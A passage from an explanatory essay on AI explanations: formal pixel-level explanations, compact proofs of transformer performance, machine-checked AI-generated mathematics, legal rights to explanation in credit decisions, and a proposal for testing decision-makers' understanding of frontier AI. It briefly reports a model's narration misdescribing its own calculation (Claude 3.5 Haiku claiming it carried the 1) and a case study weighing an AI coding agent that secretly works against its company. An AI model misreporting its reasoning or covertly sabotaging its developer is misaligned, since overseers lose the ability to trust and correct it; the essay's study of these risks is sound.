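FAME was much faster in all but one of the four cases, and its explanations were smaller in three, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller. Some of its explanations still contain pixels that a slower, exact check could remove.

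These explanations are faithful by construction, but it's unclear what a person would do with one. A digit in this dataset has 784 pixels, so a list of 225 covers more than a quarter of the picture. The guarantee is also narrow. In these tests, it covered only changes of at most 0.05 to each of the other pixels for digits and 0.01 for signs, on a brightness scale that usually runs from 0 to 1. If no change of that size could alter the label, the shortest explanation is an empty list. This is useful for showing that the decision is stable, but it doesn't explain why the network labeled an image a seven. Both papers judge explanations by their size and computing time, and neither measures whether people learn anything from them.

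### Proofs that use an understanding of the model

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used proof to test whether people had understood a model. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

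The simplest way to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value is to run it on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. This requires no understanding of how the model works, but it quickly becomes impossible for larger models. The researchers therefore examined how the models worked. Each model gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied whatever it attended to. The researchers used this account to write shorter proofs of the same claim.

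| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Treat the model's parts separately | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use how each part works | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third saves much less computation and loses another 25 points.

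The guarantee weakens because the account leaves out small irregularities in each part of the model that look like noise. If ten of them can each shift a result by 1 in either direction, they will usually partly cancel out and shift it by about 3 in total. But a proof has to allow for a shift of 10, in case they all go in the same direction. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of unexplained errors a key obstacle to using the method.

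*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to grade explanations of how a model works. A more accurate explanation yields a guarantee closer to the model's real performance, and a simpler one yields a shorter proof. This is attractive because the grade doesn't depend on how convincing anyone finds the explanation. But so far the evidence comes from models whose task could be done in one line of ordinary code. The method also requires an exact definition of success, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "good medical advice".

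### A proof that nobody has understood

A computer can verify a result that no person understands. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten AI-generated results on long-standing open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's account of the process. A model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then rewrote each argument in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, many with machine-checked proofs.

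If Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician doesn't need to trust the model that wrote it. She still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the English one, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. If a manuscript has no machine-checked proof, someone has to read the argument. Reading 722 manuscripts would take one person 18 working weeks at an hour each, which is optimistic.

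None of this requires anyone to understand why the result is true. The difference shows up even in school mathematics. The first n odd numbers add up to n²; for instance, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. To prove it, a computer can check that the claim holds for n = 1 and that adding the next odd number keeps it true:

$$n^2 + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)^2$$

A student can verify both steps and still have no idea what odd numbers have to do with squares. Then she draws a square of dots and adds an L-shaped border to make the next square. Each border needs two more dots than the last, so the borders are the odd numbers. The drawing gives her an idea she can try on cubes, though it doesn't make the theorem any more certain.

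OpenAI also published the model's narration of its thinking for each of the ten results. The narration may help mathematicians find the main idea, but Lean checks only the proof. The narration could therefore misdescribe the model's calculation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it had carried the 1.

The refused loan applicant can't rely on verification in the same way, because there is no theorem that the bank was right to refuse her. At best, someone could prove that the program followed its rules.

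### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give her the specific main reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must also be the ones the lender used, so the rule requires faithfulness. But the lender doesn't have to tell her what would change the result. If it names income as a reason because of income's SHAP value, Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies, and she can't safely infer that earning more would help.

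European law gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure used to make automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). She asked how the assessment worked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and a Viennese court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what that phrase means.

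In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 that a firm using automated credit assessment must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The wording is from the ruling's central passage, as quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection site. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it.

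The judgment rules out both extremes of Yampolskiy's mortgage example. A copy of the model is not enough, because a complex formula does not count as an intelligible explanation. A vague summary is not enough either, because it doesn't describe what the firm actually did. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

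An explanation may reveal information the firm wants to keep secret. Martens and colleagues point out that telling an applicant she would have got the loan with an income above $3,000 discloses the bank's threshold. According to the Data Protection Hub's case note on the judgment, when an explanation would disclose trade secrets, the firm gives the information to a court or regulator, which decides in closed proceedings how much the customer may see.

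Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision significantly affects a person and relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies even if an employee makes the final decision. The person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

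Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date. But *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes credit scoring. Since Article 86 covers only systems that count as high-risk, it may be of little use to an applicant before then.

| Rule | What the explanation must cover | How good it must be |
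|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | The main reasons for refusing credit | Specific and true to what the lender used |
| GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Concise, intelligible, and enough to challenge the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful |

None of these rules specifies how to measure whether a stated reason is the real one, how many readers have to understand a letter, or what readers should be able to do after reading it. Courts and regulators have to decide these questions case by case. One reason for leaving them open is that, as Martens and colleagues argue, whether an explanation is good depends on who receives it and why, so a single test of quality would suit some people badly.

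Still, the CJEU's wording comes close to something measurable. A regulator could show a lender's letters to a sample of ordinary people, ask which changes to the application would have reversed the decision, and then run the model on the changed applications to check their answers. This would test simulatability, but it wouldn't show whether the reasons in the letter were complete.

### Testing the person who decides

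All these duties concern what an institution tells the person affected. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) focus instead on the people who decide whether to train or deploy the most advanced AI systems. Developers can support such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case is no longer a reliable sign that the people who wrote it understand the system, because developers work under time pressure and AI can now write documents that look coherent whether or not anyone understands them.

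They propose two additional documents. One, an Understanding Basis, sets out why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It has to show that the argument holds together, rests on evidence and fits with what outsiders know. It also has to list the argument's simplifications and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. This standard is more practical than Yampolskiy's because it permits omissions that don't matter to the decision.

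In the other document, a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand four things well enough to decide: the decision, how she has framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. For each, she has to show that she can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise her view. She also records what she doesn't understand and whether it matters. Asking for demonstrations is sensible because people often think they understand things better than they do (the illusion of explanatory depth).

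Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for machines that work alongside people. They considered the danger that the agent might secretly work against the company. Filling in the documents led them to change both the system's design and the argument for its safety. They also applied the method to the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

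The researchers played the roles themselves and haven't yet given their tests to the decision-makers they were designed for. So it isn't known whether the tests can distinguish someone who understands a system from someone who has prepared good answers, perhaps with an AI's help. Barrett and colleagues allow that nobody may understand a system well enough, and they consider that a useful finding because it gives a decision-maker a reason not to deploy the system.
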